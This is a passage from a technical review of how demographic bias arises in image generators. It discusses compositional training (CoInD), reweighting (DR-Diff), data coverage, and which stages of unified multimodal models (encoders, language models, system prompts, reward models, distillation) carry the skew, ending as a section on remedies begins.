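Gaudi and colleagues illustrate the idea with points on a plane. Suppose dark-haired men are at (−1, −1), blond men at (1, −1) and dark-haired women at (−1, 1), and there are no blond women in the data. An ordinary model has seen "blond" only at (1, −1) and "woman" only at (−1, 1), so combining the two conditions gives points somewhere in between. If the effects of the conditions add up, the missing group must be at

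$$(1,-1) + (-1,1) - (-1,-1) = (1,1)$$

which is the correct corner of the square. The model can work this out without seeing a single blond woman, but only because the penalty assumes that hair colour changes a woman's picture in the same way as a man's.

The table shows how often pictures generated with and without CoInD had the requested attributes. The first four rows come from Gaudi and colleagues' main paper on CoInD, and the last comes from their experiment with blond women.

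| Test | Ordinary training | CoInD |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, 81 combinations missing, separate predictions | 7.40% | 52.38% |
| Three-dimensional shapes, many combinations missing, separate predictions | 51.56% | 91.10% |
| Smiling men missing, both conditions together | 2.51% | 8.63% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned without smiling men, separate prompts | 14.19% | 49.15% |
| Blond women missing | 41.33% | 85.43% |

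CoInD helped in every row, but after training from scratch it still generated a smiling man less than 9% of the time. When the researchers combined separate predictions for "smiling" and "male", a method that trains one model per attribute succeeded 24.20% of the time, compared with 8.79% for CoInD. It isn't clear why blond women were so much easier to generate than smiling men. The two experiments used different image sizes and sampling settings, which may have contributed. A smile also changes the same parts of the face that distinguish men from women, whereas hair colour is easier to change separately.

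Stable Diffusion is an exception. Its fine-tuning data contained no smiling men, but given the single prompt "photo of a smiling male celebrity", it succeeded 56.57% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning and 58.57% with CoInD. Its original training data presumably contained many smiling men. So a fine-tuned model's ability to generate a combination doesn't show that the combination is in the fine-tuning data.

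CoInD also changed the model's defaults for neutral prompts. When Gaudi and colleagues specified only the digit 4 and left the colour open, a model trained on the uneven data produced colours with an entropy of 1.71 bits, about as varied as three equally common colours. With CoInD, the entropy was 2.63 bits, equivalent to about six colours. A model that matched the training data exactly would have an entropy of 3 bits, equivalent to eight. The ordinary model therefore considerably exaggerated the imbalance in its data, perhaps because of guidance. CoInD reduced this exaggeration, but its colours were still less varied than those in the training data.

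The researchers also tested whether the generated faces were good enough to train a classifier for blond hair. They generated 20,000 faces covering all four combinations of hair colour and gender. The classifier's accuracy on its worst group was 80.7% with faces from CoInD and 55.8% with faces from the ordinary model. The best method that used only the real, incomplete data reached 73.3%. Overall accuracy was lower with CoInD (84.1%) than with the ordinary model (90.0%).

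According to Gaudi and colleagues, CoInD's main practical limits are that it needs a fixed list of attributes, with every image labelled for each one, and that developers have to retrain the model to add a new value, such as another hair colour. Web datasets seldom have such labels, though classifiers could supply some.

### More images or more combinations

A developer who can't rely on the model to fill the gaps can collect more data instead. Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, compared two ways of allocating a fixed number of images. They trained diffusion models from scratch on simple computer-drawn objects in four shapes and eight colours, giving 32 combinations. The training sets had 5,000, 10,000 or 15,000 images and varied in how many of the combinations they covered.

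Models drew the missing combinations more accurately when the training images covered more of the other combinations, even though each combination then had fewer images. Adding more images of the same combinations did not consistently improve accuracy. With 10,000 images spread over 75% of the combinations, the models got both shape and colour right for every missing combination.

The number of colours each shape appeared in seems to have been particularly important. In a further experiment with up to eight shapes and sixteen colours, accuracy on missing combinations was about 40% when each shape appeared in two colours on average, between 59% and 100% with four, and 100% with six or more. This suggests that an image generator would benefit more from pictures of women in many occupations than from the same number of pictures of women in a few. The comparison is loose, though, because a shape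 can appear in many colours but an occupation can appear with only a few genders.

Some factors didn't combine well even with high coverage. When Sethi and colleagues varied shape and the number of objects, the models drew the right shape for only 10% of missing combinations at 75% coverage, largely because they drew objects that touched and merged. Models also did poorly outside the range of their training data. A model trained on two to seven circles drew the correct number only about half the time when prompted for zero, one, eight or nine.

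*When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* (2026) reports a similar result for pictures with several objects. Accuracy on missing combinations fell as the researchers withheld more of them, and increasing the training set from 10,000 to 100,000 images helped only a little. The drop was largest for spatial relations, such as which object is to the left of another.

### Relations between two objects

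Relations are harder because a model can know both objects and still put them in the wrong places. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Skews in the Phenomenon Space Hinder Generalization in Text-to-Image Generation*, studied this with pairs of icons, one above the other, and captions that stated which was on top. They defined two properties of a training set:

- A dataset is complete if every object appears in every position at least once.
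- It is balanced if each object appears equally often in every position.

A dataset can have both properties without containing every pair. If a cup sometimes appears above other objects and sometimes below them, the model may learn what "above" means for a cup, and could then place the cup above an object it has never been paired with.

The researchers tested the models on pairs that were missing from the training data. When some icons never appeared in one of the positions, accuracy never reached 100%, and with few icons it stayed below 50%. Adding more kinds of icon helped models trained on complete but unbalanced data, but did little when the data were incomplete. Complete and balanced datasets gave perfect accuracy, although they covered a smaller share of the possible pairs than several of the other datasets.

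They then trained models on small subsets of 308 photographs, each showing two of 15 objects, such as mugs and bowls, side by side. All the subsets covered roughly half of the possible arrangements, so they differed mainly in completeness and balance.

| Objects that appear in each position | Balance | Arrangements covered | Accuracy on missing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% / 50% | 63 | 47% | 18.75% |
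| 87% / 87% | 75 | 49% | 25.93% |
| 100% / 100% | 73 | 44% | 10.17% |
| 100% / 100% | 88 | 49% | 28.50% |
| 100% / 100% | 100 | 48% | 48.64% |

Accuracy rose from about 19% in the first row to 49% in the last without more data. The third row doesn't fit a simple trend, since that subset was complete but gave the worst result. Its coverage was slightly lower, and the numbers of photographs are small, so the difference may be partly chance. Still, the result suggests that a few examples in one position aren't enough if most are in the other.

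In Chang and colleagues' breakdown, the most common error was drawing the correct objects in the wrong order, which happened in 42% of the pictures. BiasIG's couples with an East Asian husband and a White wife are a similar case. Adding pictures of East Asian men might not help if they show the men alone or with East Asian women.

The text encoder can cause the same error. Chang and colleagues trained simple classifiers to recover an object's position from the encoded caption. With CLIP's text encoder, the classifiers worked on the captions used to train them but not on new ones. With another encoder, T5, they were almost perfect. A generator that uses CLIP's encoder might therefore swap the two people in a picture even if its training images were balanced.

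### Correcting a trained model

Chang and colleagues had to train a new model for each version of the data, which would take a lot of computation for a large generator. *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in Conditional Diffusion Models via Doubly Robust Target Correction* (Sakurai and Yamanishi, 2026) proposes fine-tuning an existing model instead. The method, DR-Diff, is for models that receive a label, such as "rich", and one or more other attributes, such as a group.

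The target is a distribution in which the label and the attributes are independent. Each training example therefore receives an importance weight, which is the joint balancing weight from the section on CLIP in another form:

$$w = \frac{p(\text{label})}{p(\text{label} \mid \text{attributes})}$$

A developer could use these weights to train a new model from scratch. DR-Diff uses them to correct the old model's predictions. During fine-tuning, the model learns to predict

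$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_{\text{base}} + \eta\, w\,(\epsilon - \epsilon_{\text{base}})$$

where ε is the actual noise, ε<sub>base</sub> is the original model's prediction and η is the step size. The term in brackets is the residual, or what the original model got wrong. Examples with larger weights therefore receive larger corrections.

On average, the correction multiplies the original model's error by 1 − ηw. Error here means the distance from the best possible prediction, since no model can predict random noise perfectly. If η is 1, a weight of 0.5 halves the error and a weight of 1 removes it. A weight of 1.9 overshoots and leaves 90% of the error in the opposite direction. A weight of 2.5, which the rarer combinations in Dataset 2 would have, leaves 150%, so the prediction gets worse. Sakurai and Yamanishi therefore require η times the largest weight to be less than 2. In their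 experiments, they set η to 1 and capped the weights at 1.9.

DR-Diff is named after doubly robust estimation, a causal inference technique that tolerates errors in one of two models as long as the other is correct. If the original diffusion model is accurate, the residuals average to zero and bad weights do no harm. If it is inaccurate but the weights are right, the correction guarantees an improvement but not the correct answer, so the researchers call this property "pseudo-doubly robust". The guarantee assumes that fine-tuning reaches the ideal prediction, which may not happen with limited data.

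### How well the correction worked

Sakurai and Yamanishi first tested DR-Diff on two artificial datasets of 5,000 points each, one of clusters in two dimensions and one of spirals, known as Swiss rolls, in ten dimensions. They generated points for combinations that were extremely rare in the training data and measured how far these points were from the true distribution. The table gives the median distance, where lower is better.

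| Method | Clusters | Swiss rolls |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.73 | 4.79 |
| Original model with guidance | 1.56 | 4.08 |
| Weighted training from scratch | 0.70 | 3.77 |
| DR-Diff | 0.72 | 3.66 |

DR-Diff did about as well as weighted training from scratch, and it needed only 40 more passes through the data after the 100 or 200 used to train the original model. The original model was already good on the clusters, so there was little to correct. There, the label sets a cluster's centre and the other attribute shifts it by the same amount for every label, so the two effects add up, as CoInD assumes. In the Swiss rolls, the label also changes how quickly the spiral unwinds, so the effects of label and attribute interact. This may be why the original model did much worse on them.

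In theory, any weights between 0 and 2 should reduce the error, so the researchers also tried random weights in that range. On the Swiss rolls, random weights reduced the median distance by about 7.5%, compared with 23% for the estimated weights in the main experiment. Some of DR-Diff's gain may therefore come from additional training, but accurate weights seem to account for most of it.

The tests on real data were less direct. Sakurai and Yamanishi used DR-Diff to generate extra training examples for two classifiers, one that predicted whether law students would pass the bar exam (LSAC) and one that predicted whether online comments were toxic (Jigsaw). For each training example that a classifier tended to get wrong, they generated new examples with the same attributes, half with the original label and half with the opposite one. They compared this with repeating the difficult examples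 (oversampling) and with a standard reweighting method.

The false positive gap in the table is the difference in false positive rate between two groups. For LSAC, a false positive is a wrongly predicted pass, and the groups are White and non-White students. For Jigsaw, it is a comment wrongly called toxic, and the groups are comments that mention Black people and comments that don't.

| | Original classifier | Oversampling | Reweighting | DR-Diff |
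|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAC, accuracy | 91.1% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 90.7% |
| LSAC, false positive gap | 51.1 points | 30.5 points | 14.5 points | 43.7 points |
| Jigsaw, accuracy | 91.0% | 90.5% | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| Jigsaw, false positive gap | 8.2 points | 11.9 points | 0.3 points | 4.6 points |

DR-Diff narrowed both gaps with little loss of accuracy. Reweighting narrowed them further, but with serious errors. On LSAC, the reweighted model predicted a pass for 99% of the non-White students who failed. On Jigsaw, reweighting reduced the share of toxic comments mentioning Black people that the model caught from 47% to 25%, while DR-Diff reduced it to 40%. DR-Diff slightly widened the gap for comments that mention men, from an already small 1.4 points to 1.7.

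These results come from a single run. The researchers also didn't compare DR-Diff with extra examples from an ordinary diffusion model, so the benefit could come from adding examples with both labels rather than from the correction. Neither dataset contains images, although Sakurai and Yamanishi expect the method to extend to them.

DR-Diff would solve only part of the problem for an image generator. The model receives the group as an input, so better training on rare combinations should make its pictures of them more accurate. But this training doesn't determine which group the model draws when the prompt doesn't specify one. For each such prompt, a developer would also have to choose the group independently of the occupation.

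### When there is nothing to reweight

DR-Diff relies on two assumptions. The first is that no unobserved factor influences both the label and the output. For example, if pictures of rich people came mostly from magazines and pictures of poor people mostly from news reports, the source would affect both the caption and the lighting. The weights couldn't correct for the source if the dataset didn't record it.

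The second assumption is that every combination of label and attributes has some chance of appearing in the data. Joint balancing also requires this, because its formula divides by the combination's share. In practice, reweighting starts to have problems well before that share reaches zero.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 images of plumbers, 800 of men and 200 of women, and a developer wants each gender to count as 500. Each image of a man gets a weight of 0.625 and each image of a woman 2.5. Unequal weights make the results depend more on a few images. A standard way to express this is the effective sample size:

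$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{1000^2}{800 \times 0.625^2 + 200 \times 2.5^2} = \frac{1{,}000{,}000}{1{,}562.5} = 640$$

An average over the weighted images is about as reliable as one over 640 images with equal weights. With 990 men and 10 women, the weights are about 0.505 and 50, and the same calculation gives

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1000^2}{990 \times 0.505^2 + 10 \times 50^2} \approx \frac{1{,}000{,}000}{25{,}250} \approx 40$$

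With 1,000 men and no women, there is no image to give a weight to.

| Men / women | Weight per woman | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 800 / 200 | 2.5 | 640 |
| 990 / 10 | 50 | About 40 |
| 1,000 / 0 | Undefined | None |

The effective sample size describes statistical noise, so it doesn't directly predict how well a neural network will learn. A generator could also learn what women look like from its other training images. But if it trains on images of the same ten female plumbers fifty times as often, it may start to copy them.

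Work on classifiers points to similar problems. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) notes that training can become unstable when groups are very unequal, because a few examples get very large weights. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) cites Sagawa and colleagues (2020), who found that in models with more parameters than needed to fit the data, giving the minority more weight failed but discarding part of the majority worked. Discarding men until the numbers are equal would leave 400 images in the first dataset and only 20 in the second.

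Capping the weights avoids the instability but loses much of the correction. Under DR-Diff's cap of 1.9, each of the ten women would count 1.9 times instead of 50.

If the combination is missing, a developer needs either new data or an assumption that lets the model construct it from what it has learned. Adding 200 images of female plumbers to the 1,000 images of male plumbers would give an effective sample size of about 667 after balancing. CoInD instead assumes that the effects of conditions add up. This requires no new images, but it worked much better for blond women than for smiling men.

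BiasIG's rule doesn't distinguish rare combinations from missing ones. If women are common elsewhere in the data, its remedy would be disentanglement whether 80% or all of the plumbers are men. But reweighting may be enough in the first case, while new data is the most direct remedy in the second. The number of images of the rare combination can matter more for choosing a remedy than which cause the bias is attributed to.

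Neutral prompts are a poor way to estimate that number. A model that exactly matched the proportions in the dataset with ten women would draw only men in about 92% of batches of eight pictures, and a model trained on no women would do so in every batch. Explicit prompts separate the two cases better, as they did in the experiment with coloured digits.

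## Unified multimodal models: finding which component carries the bias

Gaudi and colleagues trained each of their digit models on a single dataset, so they knew why a combination was missing. Current image generators are often chains of components trained at different times and on different data, and any of them can introduce a skew.

Some of these generators are unified multimodal models, in which one language model both reads and generates images. A language model predicts a sequence of tokens, which are normally words or parts of words. To handle pictures, a unified model also has an image tokenizer. The tokenizer's encoder turns a picture into a sequence of image tokens, and its decoder turns such a sequence back into a picture. Given a prompt x, the language model produces image tokens z<sub>1</sub> to z<sub>T</sub> one at a time:

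$$P(z_1,\ldots,z_T \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(z_t \mid x, z_1, \ldots, z_{t-1})$$

The decoder then draws the picture. Developers often add further stages before and after these steps.

| Stage | What it does | What it learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt rewriting | Interprets or expands the user's prompt | Text, plus the developer's instructions |
| Language model | Predicts image tokens from the prompt | Text, and images paired with text |
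| Image tokenizer | Turns images into tokens and back | Images, sometimes with captions |
| Preference tuning | Adjusts the model towards pictures that people like | People's choices between pictures |
| Distillation | Trains a faster model to imitate the original | Mainly the original model's output |

### Six models compared with Stable Diffusion

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Fairness of Unified Multimodal Large Language Model for Image Generation*, tested six unified models with 50 neutral prompts about occupations, such as "nurse" and "senator". They generated 160 images per prompt and labelled gender and race with a classifier. Their bias score is the absolute difference between two groups' shares of the images, averaged over all pairs of groups. For gender, this is the gap between the shares of men and women, so a score of 0.90 means that, on average, 95% of the images for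 an occupation show the more common gender.

| Model | Gender bias | Average share of the more common gender | Race bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 0.67 | 83.5% | 0.42 |
| Emu3 | 0.83 | 91.5% | 0.42 |
| TokenFlow | 0.84 | 92% | 0.47 |
| Show-o | 0.85 | 92.5% | 0.48 |
| Janus | 0.87 | 93.5% | 0.43 |
| VILA-U | 0.89 | 94.5% | 0.48 |
| Janus-Pro | 0.90 | 95% | 0.48 |

The race scores look milder only because their scale is shorter. With four racial groups, a model that drew one race exclusively would score 0.5, since three of the six pairs of groups would differ by 1 and the other three by 0. A score of 0.48 means that the largest group fills roughly 94–97% of the pictures. (One race score that Liu and colleagues report for a fine-tuned model is 0.51, which is above the maximum, so their calculation may differ slightly from the published formula.)

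The score also doesn't depend on which group is in the majority. Models that copied Dataset 1 and Dataset 2 from the first section would both score 0.6 on "a rich person" and on "a poor person", so the benchmark can't distinguish scarcity from association. It can't show that the unified design makes bias worse either, because these models differ from Stable Diffusion in their training data as well as their design.

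### Testing the image encoder

Liu and colleagues first considered whether the bias in VILA-U comes from its image encoder. They ran a balanced set of face photographs from FairFace through the encoder and trained a linear classifier to predict gender from its output. They report high accuracy but give no figures. They reason that the decoder should also preserve gender, since it learns to reverse the encoder. Explicit prompts such as "Asian professor" also produced the requested group almost every time. They conclude that the encoder is an unlikely source of the bias.

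The classifier's success shows that the encoder keeps information about gender, but it doesn't show that the encoder is neutral. The encoder might, for example, represent men's faces in more detail than women's, and a classifier could still tell them apart easily. Müller and Berens treated the same kind of result, for sex in chest X-rays, as evidence of a problem.

FairFace also consists of faces, with little sign of occupation. An encoder could separate these faces perfectly and still give a woman in a hard hat much the same tokens as a man in one. A more direct test would encode and decode photographs of people at work, then compare the group shares before and after. If 500 of 1,000 firefighters were women before and only 450 afterwards, the tokenizer would be adding its own skew.

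The explicit prompts are better evidence about the decoder because they show that it can draw the requested group when the language model supplies suitable tokens.

### Comparing the image tokens

Next, Liu and colleagues tested the language model. They recorded VILA-U's image tokens for neutral prompts, such as "a photo of a professor", and for explicit versions, such as "a photo of a female professor". They compared the two distributions, P and Q, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

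$$D_{\text{JS}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

Here D<sub>KL</sub> is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. In bits, the result ranges from 0 (identical) to 1. VILA-U's tokens for a neutral prompt were closest to its tokens for the group it mostly drew. If it drew mostly male firefighters, for instance, its tokens for "firefighter" resembled its tokens for "male firefighter". Liu and colleagues infer that the bias comes mainly from the language model.

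This rules out the explanation that the tokens are neutral and the decoder turns them into men. But most of the result follows from the skew in the pictures. Suppose pictures of A and B use entirely different tokens, and a model draws 80% of rich people as members of A. Its tokens for "a rich person" will then be 0.11 bits from those for a rich member of A and 0.61 bits from those for a rich member of B, whether the model learned from Dataset 1 or Dataset 2.

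Finding the bias in the language model doesn't identify its cause, because the language model learns from most of the training data. VILA-U might draw male firefighters because women were rare in its training images, because they were rare among the firefighters in those images, or because the training text usually called firefighters "he". The encoder could also have contributed, since it produced the tokens for the training images. Comparing the tokens for opposed prompts, as BiasIG does with finished pictures, would at least show whether the skew depends on context.

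### Partial alignment

Unified models can also answer questions, so Liu and colleagues compared their answers with their pictures. They gave each model a blank image, asked for the gender of someone in a given occupation from the options "male", "female" and "unknown", and sampled 100 answers per question. Most models' answers strongly favoured one gender. Janus often did not pick a gender, but its pictures were still heavily skewed. Liu and colleagues call this partial alignment, meaning little bias in understanding but a lot in generation.

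The abstract presents partial alignment as a general feature of unified models, but the detailed results support it mainly for Janus, and even for Janus they describe the bias in understanding as moderate.

A difference between the two tasks could also produce this pattern alone. A model can answer "unknown" in text, but a photorealistic picture of a nurse usually has to show someone of a particular apparent gender. Janus might therefore have the same association in both tasks but show it only in pictures. Removing the "unknown" option from the text task would make the comparison fairer.

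Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned VILA-U to identify demographic groups in balanced images. Its gender bias in generation fell only from 0.89 to 0.83, and they suggest that understanding and generation may involve different internal mechanisms. They may be right, but the experiment doesn't show whether generation would improve if the model stopped assuming that an unseen nurse is a woman. The training taught it to recognise male nurses in images, which doesn't directly correct that assumption.

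### What the successful remedy reveals

Fine-tuning VILA-U to generate balanced images worked much better. Liu and colleagues used the image generator FLUX.1-dev to make 10,000 pictures for each of six groups: men, women, and White, Black, Asian and Indian people. They named the group in each prompt but paired the pictures with neutral captions for training, which avoids LAION's problem with gendered captions.

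They then added a balanced preference loss. Ordinary preference training makes one picture more likely than another, whereas this loss penalises any preference between groups:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{bal}} = \log\left[1 + \left(\sigma(\log \text{OR}) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2\right]$$

For a given prompt, OR is the odds of generating a picture of one group divided by the odds for another. The function σ converts the logarithm of this ratio into a number between 0 and 1. If the odds are equal, σ is 0.5 and the loss is zero. If the ratio is 9, σ is 0.9 and the loss is about 0.15.

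| Version of VILA-U | Gender bias | Average share of the more common gender |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.89 | 94.5% |
| Prompt that asks for diversity | 0.56 | 78% |
| Fine-tuned to identify groups | 0.83 | 91.5% |
| Fine-tuned to generate balanced images | 0.27 | 63.5% |
| Balanced images and balanced preference loss | 0.25 | 62.5% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the balanced images, which alone reduced gender bias by about 70%, compared with 71.91% for the full method. For race, adding the loss slightly worsened the result, from 0.23 to 0.26.

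This success is weak evidence about whether scarcity or association caused the bias. The synthetic images show every group equally often and spread each group evenly across occupations, so they correct both problems and would have worked for a model trained on Dataset 1, 2 or 3. Fine-tuning the language model can also compensate for a skew that began elsewhere.

Asking for diversity in the prompt achieved about half of the total reduction without any training, so VILA-U could already draw both genders in many of these occupations. A shortage of training images is therefore unlikely to explain much of the gender skew. The balance from fine-tuning also carried over to the 50 test prompts about occupations, which were separate from the fine-tuning prompts. A default shared across occupations would explain this more easily than a separate association for each one, although VILA-U may have learned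 to vary gender whenever a prompt mentions a job.

### Instructions that the user doesn't see

Many newer image generators use a language model to interpret prompts according to a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the developer. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (Park, An and colleagues, 2025) compared four generators of this kind with four that use older text encoders, using 1,024 prompts of varying complexity and ten images per prompt. The generators with a language model produced more skewed images at every level of complexity and also followed the prompts more closely.

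Park and colleagues removed the system prompt from two of the generators. The internal representations of neutral prompts became less gendered, and gendered words appeared less often when the researchers decoded these representations into text. But the bias in the pictures hardly changed. On a scale from 0 to 1, average bias across gender, age, ethnicity and appearance fell from 0.902 to 0.890 in Qwen-Image and from 0.876 to 0.867 in SANA1.5. SANA1.5's gender bias rose slightly, from 0.906 to 0.916.

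The system prompt therefore explains very little of the skew in these two models. The language model remained in place, so its associations could account for much of the rest.

Park and colleagues also found that the demographic attributes in the decoded text matched those in the picture 64% of the time. They interpret this as bias passing from the text stage to the picture. The figure is hard to assess without a baseline. If the text and the pictures each showed men 80% of the time but were independent, they would still agree on gender in 68% of cases (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A better test would be to change "he" to "she" in the decoded text and check whether the pictures change.

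### Several words, several associations

Even within a single prompt, it can be hard to tell which word causes the bias. *How Bias Binds* (Li, Chang and Chen, 2025) studied prompts such as "an assistant wearing a pink hat" in Stable Diffusion 1.5. In the model's text encoder, "pink" was close to a representation of women, while "hat" was closer to one of men.

Li and colleagues removed the component that pointed towards "woman" from different parts of the prompt. Editing "assistant", "pink" or "hat" alone barely affected the gender shown. Editing whole phrases, including the words "an" and "a", produced male characteristics. They suggest that information about a noun leaks into the words around it, so editing the noun alone leaves some of the association behind. But when they edited both "an assistant" and "a pink hat" in full, the model drew a hat with nobody wearing it, because the representation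 of "woman" also encodes that the subject is human.

Adding objects or colours to a prompt could strengthen or weaken a skew. Adding a scarf raised the bias score for assistants from below 0.6 to above 0.9, while adding a briefcase lowered it for secretaries. Green hats increased the skew for several office jobs but reduced it for farmers and guards. A diagnosis based on the prompt "an assistant" may therefore not apply to a more detailed one.

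Testing each part of the prompt separately would help. Suppose a model draws women in half of its pictures of "a person", 60% of its pictures of assistants and 80% of its pictures of people in pink hats. If the two associations combine independently, the odds multiply to 1.5 × 4 = 6, so women should appear in about 86% of the pictures of assistants in pink hats. A very different share would suggest that the combination has its own association with gender.

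Naming a group can have the same effect as naming an object. In Luo and colleagues' BiasIG tests, SDXL Turbo drew women in 51% of its pictures of "tennis player". The share fell to 40% when the prompt specified a Black player, 35% for an East Asian player and 22% for a South Asian player. Luo and colleagues suspect that the training data contain few South Asian women playing tennis.

### Preference tuning can produce both patterns

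After the main training, many developers tune a generator with a reward model, which scores pictures and is often trained on people's choices between them. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a generator maximises these scores. They kept the generator and the neutral prompt fixed and adjusted only the random noise the picture starts from. For example, they found noise that produced an Asian female doctor from the prompt "a photo of a doctor", then changed the noise step by step to raise the score.

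With the reward model HPS, 89.2% of the pictures that initially showed non-White people ended up showing people the classifier labelled White. The figure was 76.1% with ImageReward and 36.2% with CLIP. Pictures that initially showed White people nearly always continued to do so. Because the generator's weights and the prompt didn't change, the reward must have driven much of this shift, although the classifier also relied on CLIP and could have made errors.

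Abdel Magid and colleagues then scored sets of existing pictures that differed mainly in race or gender. HPS and ImageReward ranked White people highest for both positive descriptions and negative ones such as "dishonest". Another scoring model, VQAScore, ranked White people highest for positive descriptions but significantly lower for negative ones.

BiasIG attributes these two patterns to different problems in the training data. A generator tuned with the HPS reward model could draw White people whatever the context, which would count as scarcity under BiasIG's rule. But collecting more diverse photographs for the main training set would not change the reward model, and later tuning with it could bring the skew back.

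In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of tuning more directly, using a video generator. They tuned copies of one base model with different reward models and counted the men and women in videos of everyday activities. The prompts specified the person's ethnicity but not gender. In the table, a positive reward score means the reward model favoured men.

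| Reward model used for tuning | Gender score of the reward model | Men's share of the videos |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90% |
| HPSv2.0 | +0.60 | 96% |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 61% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 69% |
| Trained to favour men | +1.53 | 98% |
| Trained to favour women | −0.74 | 65% |

The last two rows are the strongest evidence. Cai and colleagues built two sets of 2.94 million pairs of pictures, each pair showing a man and a woman of the same ethnicity doing the same thing. They always marked the man as preferred in one set and the woman in the other. Reversing these labels changed men's share of the videos from 98% to 65% with the same base model.

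The preferences in existing datasets follow the same pattern. In the data behind HPSv2.0, people preferred the picture of a man for 18 of 26 activities. In the data behind PickScore, they preferred the picture of a woman for 11 of 18. The developers haven't released the data for HPSv2.1, so outsiders can't trace its preference this way. The size of the effect is also hard to predict. HPSv2.1 favoured women only slightly, but it reduced men's share more than the reward model trained to favour women did.

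The base model's male skew arose before preference tuning, yet a reward model that favoured women greatly reduced it, so here too we can't infer the cause from the remedy's success.

Reward models can also have less obvious preferences. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (*Attractive Faces*, 2026) tested reward models on edited portraits and found signs that those trained on human preferences favour attractive faces. If a generator already associates attractiveness with White people, rewarding attractiveness could increase their share of the generated images even if the reward model had no racial preference. The paper cautions that imbalances in the editing tool's training data may have made its pictures better for some attributes than for others.

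### Distilled models

In BiasIG, the three distilled versions of SDXL scored 1.5 to 3.6 points lower than SDXL on neutral prompts. They were also worse at following explicit prompts. Luo and colleagues conclude that distillation amplifies bias because it sacrifices demographic accuracy for speed.

The manifestation factor hardly changed in SDXL Turbo and LCM-SDXL, though it rose slightly in SDXL Lightning. In the first two models, distillation seems to have made the output less like the reference without changing the overall balance between BiasIG's two patterns.

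Several parts of distillation could be responsible. A distilled model learns from its teacher's output, and if the teacher uses guidance, that output may already exaggerate the associations in the original data. SDXL Turbo and SDXL Lightning are also trained with a discriminator, as GANs are, and this might make rare kinds of picture less common. But LCM-SDXL doesn't use one, and its score fell more than SDXL Turbo's. The distilled models also generate images in fewer steps, and the number of steps can affect group shares even when the model is unchanged. Comparing each distilled model with SDXL at the guidance scale used for distillation would show how much of its skew the distilled model copied from SDXL.

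### Benchmarks with clues about gender

Tests of how models understand images have a further problem, because real photographs of men and women differ in more than gender. Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, examined four widely used photo collections. A classifier given only a list of the objects in each picture predicted the person's gender correctly 71–81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With only the backgrounds, accuracy was 58–66%.

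Hirota and colleagues then changed these clues while keeping the people recognisable. They asked vision-language models questions such as "Is this person selfish?" and measured how much the rate of yes answers differed between men and women. Covering 10% of the objects changed this difference by an average of 20.1% for LLaVA-OneVision. Slightly blurring the background changed it by 166% on one of the collections. In one comparison, covering objects moved Qwen2-VL from the least biased model to the second most biased.

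Some of the largest percentage changes may reflect small starting values. For example, a difference that grows from 1 to 2.7 percentage points has increased by 170%. But the rankings also changed, so the problem can affect which model an evaluator would choose.

Hirota and colleagues tested models that read images, so their figures don't apply directly to generators. The figures still matter for unified models, because a difference in bias between understanding and generation could come partly from the test photographs. Liu and colleagues avoided this problem by using a blank image for their questions. But their encoder test used photographs, and its classifier might have relied partly on clothing or backgrounds.

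### When the training data are secret

Researchers can study VILA-U's tokens because its developers released the model. With most commercial generators, researchers see only the prompt and the picture. Balestri therefore treated Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5 as black boxes, and aimed to measure their defaults without speculating much about the causes.

Comparing models from several developers can narrow the possibilities a little. *Generating the Modal Worker* (van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 1.5 million written descriptions of workers generated by GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium. All four models tended to reduce an occupation to one demographic profile, and housekeepers were almost always Hispanic. The paper argues that a pattern shared by models from different countries and companies suggests a common source.

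That source could be similar web data, similar preference tuning, or text that one model generated and another learned from. Agreement between models can't distinguish these possibilities, but disagreement can be more useful. In Balestri's audit, Gemini and GPT both defaulted to White but had opposite gender skews, so at least some of the gender difference must come from something the two companies did differently.

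Comparisons between open and commercial models are harder to interpret. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) found that, across five occupations, men made up 84.5% of the pictures from four Stable Diffusion models and 68.5% of those from GPT-image-1. The GPT-image-1 figure comes from only 20 pictures per occupation and a single prompt, so the estimate for one occupation could be wrong by about 20 percentage points. Even if the difference is real, it could come from better training data, a hidden instruction to vary gender, or preference tuning.

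Outsiders can still run paired and explicit prompts on these models, but finding the stage responsible for a bias requires changing one stage while keeping the others fixed. A developer could do this without releasing the training data by generating pictures from the same prompts before and after preference tuning, and with and without the system prompt, then publishing each group's share of the pictures for each version.

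## Prompt rewriting and fine-tuning: remedies applied without a diagnosis

Imposing the desired proportions directly can correct a generator's pictures even when we don't know which stage causes the skew, because it works in much the same way whether the training data look like Dataset 1, 2 or 3. In BiasIG, Luo and colleagues tested three such methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5. One steers the picture during generation, one rewrites the prompt, and one fine-tunes the model.

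### How the three methods work

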